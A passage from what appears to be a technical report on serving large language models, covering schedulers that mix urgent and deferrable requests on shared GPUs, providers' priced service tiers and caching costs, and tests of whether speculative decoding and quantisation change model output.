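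Copying the cache is far quicker than recomputing it, but a full pause and restart still took five to seven seconds, because a different model was using the GPUs and the server also had to move the weights. Valve recomputes the cache because copying it out would take too long when an urgent request needs the memory immediately. It frees the memory blocks that would require the least recomputation, which reduced the loss in throughput of patient work by 23% to 40% compared with freeing the oldest blocks first.

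*Serving Hybrid LLM Loads with SLO Guarantees Using CPU-GPU Attention Piggybacking* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniServe, a system that moves part of the work of patient requests to the cluster's CPUs, which are mostly idle during inference. During decode, the model's attention step reads the KV cache, and its dense layers do most of the arithmetic. In a batch of ten requests, a CPU took 7.6 times as long as an A100 GPU to compute attention, but 498 times as long to compute the main dense layers. OmniServe therefore moves only the attention step to the CPUs, along with the requests' KV caches. The GPU continues with other requests and adds the CPU's results to a later step.

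### One scheduling decision, step by step

Sun and colleagues' scheduler, HyGen, mixes urgent and patient requests for the same model. Before each step, it predicts how much time each request would add, using a formula fitted to timings from the same hardware. Each step also has a time limit, which Sun and colleagues find by testing which limits keep urgent requests within their target.

Suppose the limit on a step is 40 milliseconds. Using the same invented times as before, a step takes 10 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per decoding request, and every 100 prompt tokens add 4 milliseconds. A step can include at most 512 prompt tokens. The machine is decoding 8 urgent and 30 patient requests when an urgent request with a 1,200-token prompt arrives. It finishes the current step, which takes up to 40 milliseconds, and the scheduler then plans the next one.

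1. The fixed time and the 8 urgent requests take 14 milliseconds, which leaves 26.
2. The new prompt comes next. The remaining time would be enough for 650 of its tokens, but the limit is 512, which take 20.5 milliseconds.
3. The remaining 5.5 milliseconds are enough for 11 of the 30 patient requests. The other 19 get no token in this step.

The second step is the same. In the third step, only 176 prompt tokens are left, so all 30 patient requests fit again, along with about 100 tokens of a waiting patient prompt. The new user gets a first token after about 120 milliseconds, plus up to 40 milliseconds for the step already running when the request arrived. The 8 urgent users already being served still get a token at least every 40 milliseconds. Most of the delay falls on patient requests, 19 of which miss two tokens each.

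If there is not enough memory for the new request's KV cache, the scheduler interrupts a patient request and tries again. HyGen normally keeps an interrupted request's state, though its design also supports deleting or moving it.

The example also shows that if the scheduler underestimates the time a patient prompt will take, urgent users wait longer, because the machine can't remove a request once the step has begun.

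### Results of the trials

The trials differ in their baselines and in how closely they resemble real service. The table groups them into production use, tests that replay recorded traffic on real machines, and simulations.

| System | Kind of test | Compared with | Gain | Effect on urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyGen (Sun and colleagues) | replay on small servers | urgent-only and mixed serving | 3.9 to 5.8 times the throughput | within the chosen target |
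| OmniServe (Mo and colleagues) | tests on four A100s and four CPU machines | other mixed-serving systems | up to 9.85 times the patient throughput | up to 1.48 times the share of requests on target |
| PolyServe (Zhu, Shi and colleagues) | simulation | existing schedulers | 1.23 times the useful throughput with disaggregation, 1.18 with chunked prefill | gain counts only requests on target |
| Valve (Liu, Liu and colleagues) | production, about 8,000 GPUs | the same GPUs without patient work | patient work running 34.6% of the time | first token under 5% later, later tokens under 2% slower (replay) |
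| DeltaServe (Chen and colleagues) | replay of Nutanix traffic | a separate GPU for fine-tuning | 39% more fine-tuning | all requests on target |
| ModelLess (Shi and colleagues) | four-hour replay on one server | restarting interrupted requests | 22% more patient tokens | slowest 1% wait at least 10 s for a first token |

The large multiples for HyGen and OmniServe partly reflect low baselines. HyGen ran models with 7 and 14 billion weights on servers with four GPUs. The urgent traffic came from a one-hour Azure record, which Sun and colleagues thinned out to suit the hardware, and the patient work was summarising scientific papers. A machine that serves only urgent requests is idle much of the time, so almost any extra work multiplies its output. HyGen's multiple therefore depends as much on how idle the baseline was as on the scheduler. OmniServe's patient throughput is also measured against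 a low baseline, because earlier systems leave patient requests little GPU memory.

Valve provides the strongest evidence that sharing works at scale. Tencent had used it for more than three months when Liu, Liu and colleagues measured a week of production traffic. Patient work ran for 34.6% of the time and would otherwise have needed 2,170 GPUs of its own, about 27% of the fleet. An hour of borrowed GPU time therefore did roughly three quarters of the work of an hour on a dedicated GPU. They measured the delays to urgent requests by replaying ten pairs of workloads on a test cluster, and they do not report how much live users' waits changed.

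JD.com also uses xLLM in production, including for its shopping chatbot and customer service. xLLM keeps one group of machines for work with strict latency limits and another for work with looser ones, and patient decoding can run in either. The report's main result is that xLLM achieves up to 2.2 times the throughput of vLLM on Huawei's Ascend chips. That figure covers the whole serving program, so we can't tell from it how much sharing machines contributed.

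DeltaServe fills spare capacity with fine-tuning instead of patient requests. The fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added weights to new data. The first half of each training step is the same calculation as prefill, so the server can add a training example to an ordinary batch like one more prompt. The second half runs as a separate process that gives way to urgent requests after each layer. Before admitting an example, the scheduler predicts the delay it would cause and checks that delay against the latency targets.

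On the Nutanix traffic, DeltaServe met its targets for every urgent request, while a rival system, LLMStation, met them for 85% and did about a third as much fine-tuning. The study's main measure was missed targets, so fine-tuning may still have made some of DeltaServe's answers arrive later than they would have on a dedicated machine, though still on time.

### Shared machines or separate pools

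Separate pools are simpler. Patient work can't delay urgent requests because it runs on different machines, and the provider can tune each pool for its own kind of request. The drawback is that the urgent pool has spare capacity every night while the patient pool may have a queue.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a simulation of one day of Microsoft's traffic. Each of the four models had 20 running copies in each region. In one version, 16 copies served urgent requests and 4 served patient ones. In the other, all 20 served both, and patient requests joined only when urgent work filled less than 60% of the memory available for caches. The table gives the longest wait among the fastest 95% of requests for the two larger models.

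| Model | First token, separate | First token, shared | Whole answer, separate | Whole answer, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-176B | 14.5 s | 12.9 s | 55.3 s | 53.3 s |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.9 s | 34.5 s | 98.3 s | 99.1 s |

Sharing made little difference to waiting times, and in one region it saved 52 machine-hours over the day. That is under 3% of the 1,920 hours the region's 80 copies could run in a day, although it is a larger share of the hours in use. Sharing saved nothing for the two smaller models because they had so little traffic that both arrangements kept the minimum number of copies running.

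Predicting each hour's traffic and adjusting the number of model copies in advance cut machine-hours for Llama 2 70B by 18% to 25% compared with the shared arrangement, which only reacted to load. The version with the largest saving removed copies immediately and made some requests slower. These results come from a simulator whose timing predictions were within 3% of real measurements on single machines, but a simulation of three regions could still miss failures and slow restarts.

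In the ModelLess trial, the method that restarted interrupted requests crashed three times in four hours, causing 1.2% of urgent requests to fail. The method that paused and resumed patient requests had no crashes, but Shi and colleagues ran each method only once. A provider that moves to shared machines takes on this extra complexity, which the simulations leave out.

A provider can also share capacity without mixing requests on the same chip. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps inactive copies of several models ready and moves GPUs from models with spare capacity to models that are falling behind. In seven traffic tests, the time within which 95% of requests finished was 12% to 79% shorter than with a system that scaled each model separately. Some tests used artificial surges, which suit a method built for sudden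 changes.

### Delays that reach urgent users

The main objection to sharing is that patient work slows urgent requests in ways that averages hide. Mo and colleagues tested the common precaution of reserving memory for urgent requests, using a 70-billion-weight Llama model on four A100 GPUs. With 80% of the KV cache reserved, urgent users still waited 1.47 times as long for each token as they did without patient work, because the two kinds of request competed for processing time and memory bandwidth.

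The ModelLess trial shows the same problem with first tokens. The median urgent request waited only about 0.17 seconds, but about 12% waited more than 2 seconds, and the slowest 1% waited at least 10. The slow requests arrived after the server had lent the GPUs to the patient model, so they had to wait while the server removed that model and reactivated the urgent one.

Defenders of sharing have three main replies. HyGen and DeltaServe predict the delay and admit patient work only if urgent requests will still meet their targets. This keeps the provider's promise, but it lets patient work use up the margin, so an urgent user may get the slowest service the target allows. OmniServe reduces the competition by moving part of the patient work off the GPU. Valve stops patient work almost immediately, and in its replays this appears to keep delays small. Only Valve's approach has evidence from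 thousands of production GPUs, but its delay figures come from the test cluster.

Another option is to lend out only the capacity of services that can tolerate an occasional long wait. The choice matters because the delays are unevenly spread. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, putting models to sleep after two minutes delayed 0.1% of all requests and raised the average wait by 4 milliseconds. But at thresholds between 30 seconds and two minutes, 10% to 20% of services had most of their requests delayed, because they had so little traffic that nearly every request had to wake the model. With sleep thresholds tuned to each service, Ant could lend 48% of the GPU time under a loose target based on the median wait and on timeouts, but only 15% if no service could have more than 1% of its requests wait for a model to wake.

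## Price lists and terms of the service tiers

To fill idle machines with requests that can wait, a scheduler must know which ones they are, and providers mostly find this out by charging different prices for different waits. In early December 2026, a token from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model cost twelve times as much on the company's most expensive tier as on its cheapest.

### The tiers on sale

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on the standard tier, according to the company's price list, *Flagship models*. The batch tier costs half as much and the fast tier twice as much. The ultrafast tier costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March, the multiple that already applies to GPT-6 Astra.

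OpenAI also sells two options between standard and batch. A program can send a request in the background and check later whether the answer is ready. Tokens cost 30% less than standard if the program accepts a wait of up to two hours, and 40% less if it accepts a wait of up to eight hours.

The table compares these tiers with those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Its sources are the Anthropic and Google guides, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock service tiers* and Microsoft's *Use Flex processing with Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models (preview)* (2026). Bedrock is AWS's service for models from several developers. AWS sets its premiums and discounts model by model.

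| Tier | Price relative to standard | Speed or wait | Guarantee | When capacity runs short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ultrafast | 3× for GPT-6.2 until 28 February 2027, otherwise 6× | up to 14× standard speed (figure for GPT-5.6 Sol) | none listed | rate limits apply |
| OpenAI fast | 2× | up to 2.5× standard speed | 99.9% uptime; speed only for GPT-5.6 and older | may downgrade to standard |
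| OpenAI background windows | 0.7× or 0.6× | within 2 or 8 hours | none listed (beta) | queue |
| OpenAI flex (closing) | 0.5× | slower, no figure | none | refusal without charge |
| OpenAI batch | 0.5× | within 24 hours | none on speed | queue |
| Anthropic fast | about 2× | up to 2.5× output speed | none listed | refusal; Claude Code retries at standard speed |
| Anthropic batch | 0.5× | usually within 24 hours | none on speed | queue |
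| Google priority | 1.75× to 2× | seconds | other tiers can't interrupt it | downgrade to standard |
| Google flex | 0.5× | target of 1 to 15 minutes | none | interruption or refusal |
| Google batch | 0.5× | target of 24 hours | none on speed | queue with automatic retries |
| AWS priority | premium | up to 25% higher output speed on most supported models | none listed | goes ahead of standard |
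| AWS flex | discount | longer waits | none listed | goes behind standard |
| Microsoft priority | premium | lower, steadier waits | latency target for supported models | not stated |
| Microsoft flex (preview) | 0.5× | variable | none | refusal |
| Microsoft batch | discount | target of 24 hours | none on speed | queue |

The benefits of the more expensive tiers differ by provider. OpenAI and Anthropic sell faster decoding, up to 2.5 times the standard speed on their fast tiers and up to 14 times on OpenAI's ultrafast tier. Google sells protection from being pushed aside but gives no figure for output speed, and AWS mainly sells a better place in the queue. When there is no queue, the response to a priority request at Google may arrive no sooner than the response to a standard one.

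AWS and Microsoft also let customers reserve capacity. At AWS, customers commit for one or three months and pay a fixed monthly price for each thousand tokens per minute they reserve. This suits steady traffic, because customers pay for the reserved capacity even when they don't use it.

### How the menu grew

OpenAI and Anthropic both began selling batch processing at half price in 2024. In spring 2025, OpenAI added flex for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. McKay reported in *OpenAI Introduces 'Flex Processing'* that flex was meant for background work such as testing models. On 27 June 2025, OpenAI added priority processing, which offered shorter and more consistent waits at a higher price.

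Anthropic began selling faster decoding in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists launch prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 at standard speed. An introductory offer halved the fast prices until 16 February.

The premium has since dropped from six times the standard rate to about twice. Fast mode costs $10 and $50 on Claude Opus 5, $8 and $40 on the newer Opus 5.5, and $16 and $80 on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI set the same multiple on 30 July 2026, when it renamed priority processing to fast mode. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* promised up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price.

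The price fell from six times the standard rate to twice that rate, while the claimed speedup stayed at 2.5 times. In benchmarks of open models, a speedup of this size costs roughly four to seven times as much in hardware, so the new price suggests that the companies have better software than the benchmarks used or that the standard price includes a wide margin. The lower price also makes the offer worthwhile for far more buyers. In Erdil's formula for the value of speed, a buyer needed an exponent above 1.96 to gain at the old price but needs only about 0.76 at the new one.

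Google added its flex and priority tiers on 2 April 2026. Loher and Harrirou (2026) explained in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* that developers had previously needed one system for live requests and another for batch files. Now they can mark each ordinary request as urgent or able to wait.

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI previewed its ultrafast tier, running on Cerebras chips, for a few customers of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the tier became generally available in the API on 29 September for GPT-6 Astra and on 8 October for GPT-6.1 Sol. On 17 November, OpenAI introduced the two-hour and eight-hour windows and announced that new models will not support flex. Older models keep flex until OpenAI sets a closing date.

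### What a fast price includes

Fast tiers mainly shorten decode. OpenAI describes even ultrafast mode as reducing the time between output tokens. The median Codex call takes 6.1 seconds, and about half of that passes before the first token. If ultrafast mode made only decode 14 times faster, the call would still take 3.3 seconds, so the customer would pay six times the standard price for a call that is 1.8 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the Cerebras machines also ran prefill faster.

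The guarantees are weaker than the advertised speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime on every listed model, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also guarantees more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. According to the footnotes, the guarantees cover only Enterprise customers, and OpenAI measures speed by the median request in each five-minute period. Half of the requests in a period can therefore be slower than 80 tokens per second without breaking the guarantee, and in 1% of periods, about seven hours a month, even the median can be slower.

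By OpenAI's figures, the guaranteed 80 tokens per second is roughly 1.5 times the standard speed, compared with the headline 2.5 times. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, standard GPT-5.6 Sol runs at about 54 tokens per second, and 2.5 times that would be about 134.

OpenAI does not guarantee a speed for its newest models. The speed column is blank for every GPT-6 model, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and OpenAI's fast mode guide confirms that GPT-6 Astra has no latency guarantee. Customers who pay double for these models have to measure the speed they get.

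Long prompts add a second surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that if a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, the whole request costs twice as much for input and cache use and 1.5 times as much for output. The higher rates therefore apply to an agent's entire conversation even if it is only slightly past the limit. The fast tier also doubles the base price, and the two increases multiply, raising GPT-6.2 Astra's input rate from $8 to $32 and its output rate from $40 to $120. Anthropic's fast rate stays the same for prompts of up to a million tokens.

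The available tiers also depend on data location, cloud platform and subscription plan. OpenAI does not offer fast or ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra to customers who need their data processed in the EU, though it offers both for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's fast mode is unavailable through Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's cloud. Claude subscribers pay for fast mode from separate usage credits, even when their plan still has unused capacity. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to switch it on first.

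### Downgrades, refusals and queues

OpenAI may downgrade fast requests to standard speed and price when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic takes about 40 minutes to triple and 85 minutes to grow tenfold. Sun and colleagues found that request rates on Microsoft's Azure can change threefold within minutes, so a product with a sudden rush of users could easily exceed that pace. If cached tokens count, about eight median coding-agent calls a minute are enough to reach the million-token threshold.

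OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* gives a narrower rule, under which OpenAI downgrades requests only when a customer's traffic is growing too fast and fast mode is already performing badly. It calls such cases rare. Both accounts could be accurate if the guide omits the second condition, but customers can't tell which rule applies. Under either rule, downgrades are most likely when demand is high, which is when customers most want speed. OpenAI advises against sending large data-processing jobs to fast mode, because their sudden volume can use up the allowance that live users need. All of a customer's projects share one limit.

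Google also downgrades extra requests to the standard tier when a customer exceeds its priority limit, and it labels each response with the tier that served it.

Anthropic's API instead refuses requests that exceed fast mode's separate rate limit, and the error includes how long to wait. Anthropic's software library retries twice by default, and developers can write code that resends the request at standard speed. Claude Code does this automatically and returns to fast mode after a pause. Which approach is better depends on the product. For a customer-service chatbot, a slow answer is better than an error. A program that needs an answer within two seconds gains nothing from a late one, and a refusal lets it try something else immediately.

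Flex requests have the lowest priority for capacity. When there isn't enough, OpenAI returns an error and charges nothing. Microsoft does the same, and it also rejects flex requests for models that don't support the tier instead of running them at the standard rate. Google may interrupt a running flex request when standard traffic rises. Slow requests can also time out, because OpenAI's library stops waiting after 10 minutes by default. OpenAI's examples extend the limit to 15.

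A developer can retry a refused request on the standard tier, but each retry reduces the saving. If a fifth of flex requests end up on the standard tier, the average price is 0.6 times the standard rate, which is what OpenAI charges for its eight-hour window. If two fifths do, the average is 0.7, the same as the price for the two-hour window.

### Prompt caching and the cost of switching speed

Caching repeated text can save a customer more than choosing a slower tier. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the ordinary rate. Google discounts cached tokens by 90% but also charges for storing them. Both discounts are much larger than the 50% discount for waiting a day.

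Claude's fast and standard speeds use separate caches, so a user who turns on fast mode in the middle of a conversation pays the full fast input price for the whole conversation so far. On Opus 5.5, this costs $0.95 for a conversation of 119,000 tokens, the median number of tokens reused by Zhu and colleagues' coding calls. The fast-mode output of about 110 median calls costs the same amount. Switching at 500,000 tokens costs $4. Each later change of speed again requires reading at least part of the conversation uncached.

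Anthropic therefore recommends turning fast mode on at the start of a session. The charge for switching mid-session makes it expensive to use fast mode only for the few urgent minutes of a long session, which would otherwise be the obvious way to save money. Claude Code's automatic return to standard speed probably causes the same charge, since it also moves the conversation to the other cache.

OpenAI's cached-input discount also applies on the fast tier, and OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a separate cache for that tier. GPT-6 Astra users can change the reasoning effort during a conversation without losing the cached beginning.

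### When a batch job costs more than an immediate one

The table shows what the same median agent call, with 119,000 repeated tokens, 875 new ones and 214 tokens of output, would cost on GPT-6.2 Astra with and without a cache hit. The prices exclude the surcharge for storing text in the cache.

| Tier | Repeated text in the cache | Repeated text not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $0.38 | $5.81 |
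| Fast | $0.13 | $1.94 |
| Standard | $0.06 | $0.97 |
| Two-hour window | $0.04 | $0.68 |
| Batch | $0.03 | $0.48 |

A batch call that misses the cache costs more than seven times as much as a standard call that hits it. It also costs more than an ultrafast call that hits the cache, even at the full ultrafast price scheduled for March.

Bulk jobs can lose money the same way. For example, a job might process 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, sending the same 10,000 tokens of instructions with every document and generating 200 tokens per answer. If every request reads the instructions from the cache, the job costs $16 on the standard tier and $8 in batch. If no request does, the batch job costs $46. The batch job needs a cache hit rate of about 79% to match the $16 standard cost.

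For GPT-6.2 Astra, an immediate request is cheaper than a batch request that misses the cache when

cached share of the prompt > 0.53 + 2.6 × (output tokens ÷ input tokens)

With very short answers, immediate processing is cheaper than batch processing once a little over half of the prompt comes from the cache. If the output is longer than about 18% of the prompt, batch is cheaper even when it misses the cache.

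Batch requests can miss the cache because the provider decides when each one runs. OpenAI's ordinary cache entry for these models lasts 30 minutes, and requests spread over a day may run after it has expired. Customers can store text for 12 hours instead, but writing it to the cache then costs 2.5 times the input rate rather than 1.25 times. If a program uses the same text more than 30 minutes apart, the 12-hour cache saves money from the third use.

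Fronset, which sells a service that directs requests to cheap models, found in its December 2026 report *Batch Discounts Run 25% to 76%* that four OpenAI models cost more in batch than in immediate processing on some tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $0.69 in batch and $0.51 in immediate processing on a task that extracts topics from text. The gap was similar for GPT-6.1 Terra on the same task, and for GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on two other tasks.

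OpenAI's batch prices for these models, including those for cached tokens, are all half the standard prices, so the extra cost must come from how many tokens OpenAI billed or which rate it applied. Fronset doesn't explain the difference. If output length were the cause, the batch run would need about 2.7 times as many tokens as the immediate one, which is a lot for the same model doing the same task. Caching explains the gap more easily. If the batch run missed the cache entirely, the tokens that the immediate run read from the cache would have to make up about two thirds of the task's cost at full price. The published figures for the other three models give 64% to 70%, though rounding makes these rough.

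Caching is therefore the most likely explanation, but Fronset's data aren't enough to confirm it. GPT-6 Sol also has a 90% discount on cached text, yet it cost 49% to 52% less in batch than in immediate runs on nearly all of 35 kinds of work. Fronset uses fixed template prompts, and if it sends the same ones several times in quick succession, its immediate runs would use cached text more often than a customer's would. The Claude models in Fronset's data cost roughly half as much in batch, as expected.

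Fronset also reports that quality was the same in both modes. Some of the scores agree to the second decimal place, despite error margins of 0.18 or 0.36. Separate measurements would rarely agree this closely, so Fronset may have measured quality once and assigned the score to both modes.

Fronset advises customers to keep these four models on immediate processing for the affected tasks. Checking the cache first is safer, because a batch job that hits it would cost half as much. Since August 2026, customers have been able to compare cache hits by service tier in OpenAI's dashboard, and since September a diagnostic tool has shown why a request missed the cache.

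### The 24-hour window and agents

A 24-hour batch suits independent calls, which can all finish within one window, but an agent's sequential calls may each have to wait through a new window. The 24 hours are an upper limit or a target, and results can come back sooner, but a developer can't rely on that when planning a chain of calls. A chain of nine calls could take nine days with 24-hour windows, three days with eight-hour windows and 18 hours with two-hour windows.

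With flex, nine calls made one after another would take at most two and a quarter hours at Google's longest target of 15 minutes per call, and they would cost half the standard price. Google recommends flex for work in which each call depends on the previous one's output, and AWS lists multi-step agents among the uses of flex. The program sends ordinary requests and waits for each answer, so the developer doesn't have to prepare batch files or keep checking for results.

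Short waits also make cache hits more likely. If a call returns within 15 minutes, the next call can still use the conversation stored in a 30-minute cache. With a two-hour window, the entry may expire between calls. The median call in the table would then cost $0.68, ten times the price of a standard call that hits the cache, instead of $0.04. Agents in the longer windows therefore need the 12-hour cache, which adds only about a cent per call at standard rates because an agent typically adds fewer than a thousand new tokens each time.

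OpenAI's decision to phase out flex reopens the gap for its newest models. In *Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*, a developer on the company's forum asked for more choices than a single 24-hour window, suggesting 25% off for results within 16 hours and 75% off for waits of several days. Another user recommended combining flex with background requests. OpenAI's new windows are more generous than the first suggestion, with 40% off for eight hours, but its list has nothing like the discount suggested for waits of several days. Agents that could use flex pay more under the new windows, which take 30% or 40% off instead of 50%, but they get a stated time limit.

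OpenAI gives most of its discount for the first two hours of waiting. Waiting up to two hours earns 30 percentage points, another six hours earn ten more, and a further 16 hours earn the last ten. This would make sense if OpenAI is mainly concerned with short surges in demand, since a two-hour delay is enough to move a request past most of them. Moving work from the afternoon to the night takes longer and earns relatively little extra discount.

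Some agents can run inside one window. OpenAI designed background requests for tasks that take several minutes, and one request can include several steps if the model uses only tools that OpenAI runs, such as web search. An agent that runs a company's own test suite usually has to return each result in a new request and wait again. On GPT-6.2, the agent's developer has to either pay the standard price or accept a wait of up to two hours per call. Google and Microsoft still offer half-price flex processing, but Microsoft's is a preview without any guarantee.

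## Laboratory tests of whether speed-ups change the output

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their fast tiers as the same model at a higher speed. Whether a faster answer is as good depends on how the provider gained the speed. To generate each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one according to these probabilities, called the model's *output distribution*. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the server always picks the most probable token.

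Some ways of going faster keep this distribution, and others replace it with an approximation.

| Way of going faster | What it changes | Output distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches, more or faster chips | the time each step takes | the same, apart from rounding |
| Prompt caching, chunked prefill, disaggregation | when and where the server computes the KV cache | the same, apart from rounding |
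| Exact speculative decoding | the number of tokens per step | the same, apart from rounding |
| Lossy speculative decoding | which guessed tokens the server accepts | different |
| Quantisation | the precision of the stored numbers | different |
| KV cache compression | what the model can look up about earlier text | different |
| A smaller model | the weights themselves | different |

### Speculative decoding

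*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) described a method in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. One round has four steps.

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all of them in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
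3. The server goes through the guesses in order and accepts or rejects each one. At the first rejection, it throws away the remaining guesses.
4. The server draws one more token, either to replace the rejected guess or to follow the last accepted one.

Checking adds little time because the chip reads the large model's weights once per pass, however many tokens it checks. Below Erdil's critical batch size, the chip also has idle arithmetic units that can do the extra work.

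The acceptance rule keeps the output distribution identical to the large model's. Let p be the probability that the large model gives a token and q the probability that the draft model gives it. If q is no larger than p for a guessed token, the server accepts the guess. Otherwise it accepts the guess with probability p ÷ q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

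Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time, and the server accepts three quarters of these proposals (0.6 ÷ 0.8), so "yes" appears 60% of the time. The server replaces the rejected proposals, 20% of the total, with "no", the only token to which the draft model gave too low a probability. The draft model proposes "no" the other 20% of the time, and the server always accepts it. "No" therefore appears 40% of the time, which matches the large model's probability. The rule reproduces the large model's probabilities with any draft model, so a poor draft model slows the answer without making it worse.

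If the large model alone takes a time T per token, the mean time per token becomes

T × (1 + γc) × (1 − α) ÷ (1 − α^(γ+1))

where γ is the number of guesses per round, c the draft model's time per token as a fraction of T, and α the chance that the server accepts a guess. With five guesses, an acceptance rate of 80% and a draft model that takes 5% of the large model's time, a round yields 3.7 tokens on average and takes 1.25 T. The mean time per token is 0.34 T, so the answer arrives almost three times as fast. The large model also does about 63% more arithmetic per token, because it checks guesses that the server then discards. The formula assumes that this extra arithmetic takes no extra time, which stops being true in large batches.

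Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of two to three times on a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the method on vLLM with realistic batches. With EAGLE, which adds a small drafting layer to the large model, Llama 3.1 8B ran 1.73 times as fast on school mathematics problems at a batch size of one, but only 1.21 times as fast at 128. Some versions draft a branching tree of alternatives instead of a single chain. A tree with 21 guesses was slightly faster than a chain of three at a batch size of one, but by a batch size of 64 it was slower than ordinary decoding on every task. On one task, the tree gained 2.92 tokens per round, compared with 2.25 for the chain, but required checking seven times as many guesses.

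Other tests found different break-even points. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speedup of more than 2.5 times for a coding agent at a batch size of one, and a slowdown at batch sizes above 32. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), a report from Meta, found that the speedup shrank with batch size for the large Llama 4 Maverick but grew for Llama 3.1 8B. The speedup also depends on how fast the draft model is relative to the main model. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a draft model took about 12.5% as long per pass as a 70-billion-weight model but 37.5% as long as an 8-billion-weight one, so the smaller model gained much less. When the model is editing code, copying likely passages from the prompt can work better than using any draft model.

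Speculative decoding therefore suits fast tiers best, because they run small batches. On a batch tier it may save nothing, and a provider can switch it off without changing answer quality.

A provider can go faster still by accepting guesses that the exact rule would reject. In *Margins, Not Windows*, Urbán, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that accepts a guess if the large model considers it at least a fifth as likely as its own first choice. In the yes/no example at temperature zero, the large model would always write "yes", but this rule would also accept "no". Combined with a better way of shaping the draft tree, the rule made three models with about 8 billion weights up to 56% faster than EAGLE-3, the newer version of EAGLE. On average, each model kept 94% to 96% of its accuracy on mathematics and coding tests. The new draft trees alone gave average speed gains of 11% to 30%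 without changing the output distribution, so a good part of the speed-up required no loss of accuracy.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

*Quantisation* means storing numbers with fewer bits. Models usually come with 16 bits per weight. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the server rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Halving the bits halves the data the chip reads for each token.

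Using lower-precision numbers reduces accuracy only slightly on short tests. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found that 8-bit floating-point numbers had practically no effect on accuracy. With 8-bit integers, accuracy fell by 1% to 3% per task, and 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit integers.

Longer reasoning is more sensitive to rounding. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested open reasoning models on six sets of mathematics, science, logic and coding questions. The table gives their results for two models and two popular rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ.

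| Model | Bits per weight | Accuracy (GPTQ) | Accuracy (AWQ) | Extra reasoning tokens (GPTQ) | Extra reasoning tokens (AWQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5% | 72.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 71.6% | 73.2% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 67.1% | 45.7% | 49% | 276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8% | 74.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 74.7% | 68.4% | 19% | 33% |

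At 4 bits, accuracy barely changed, but the models wrote more before answering, often repeating steps, which can cancel the gain in speed. On one set of questions, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version took 285, although the 4-bit version generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. A customer who pays by the token would also pay for the extra reasoning. Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per set, too few to make differences of a point or two in accuracy reliable. The effect on length is more convincing because it grows steadily as precision falls, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports the same pattern.

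Losses are larger on long coding tasks than on short tests. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tested compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes. One 3-bit version scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 97.7% for the 16-bit model, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the 16-bit model. The table gives each version's result as a share of the 16-bit model's result in the same test set-up. Terminal Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

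| Compressed version | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

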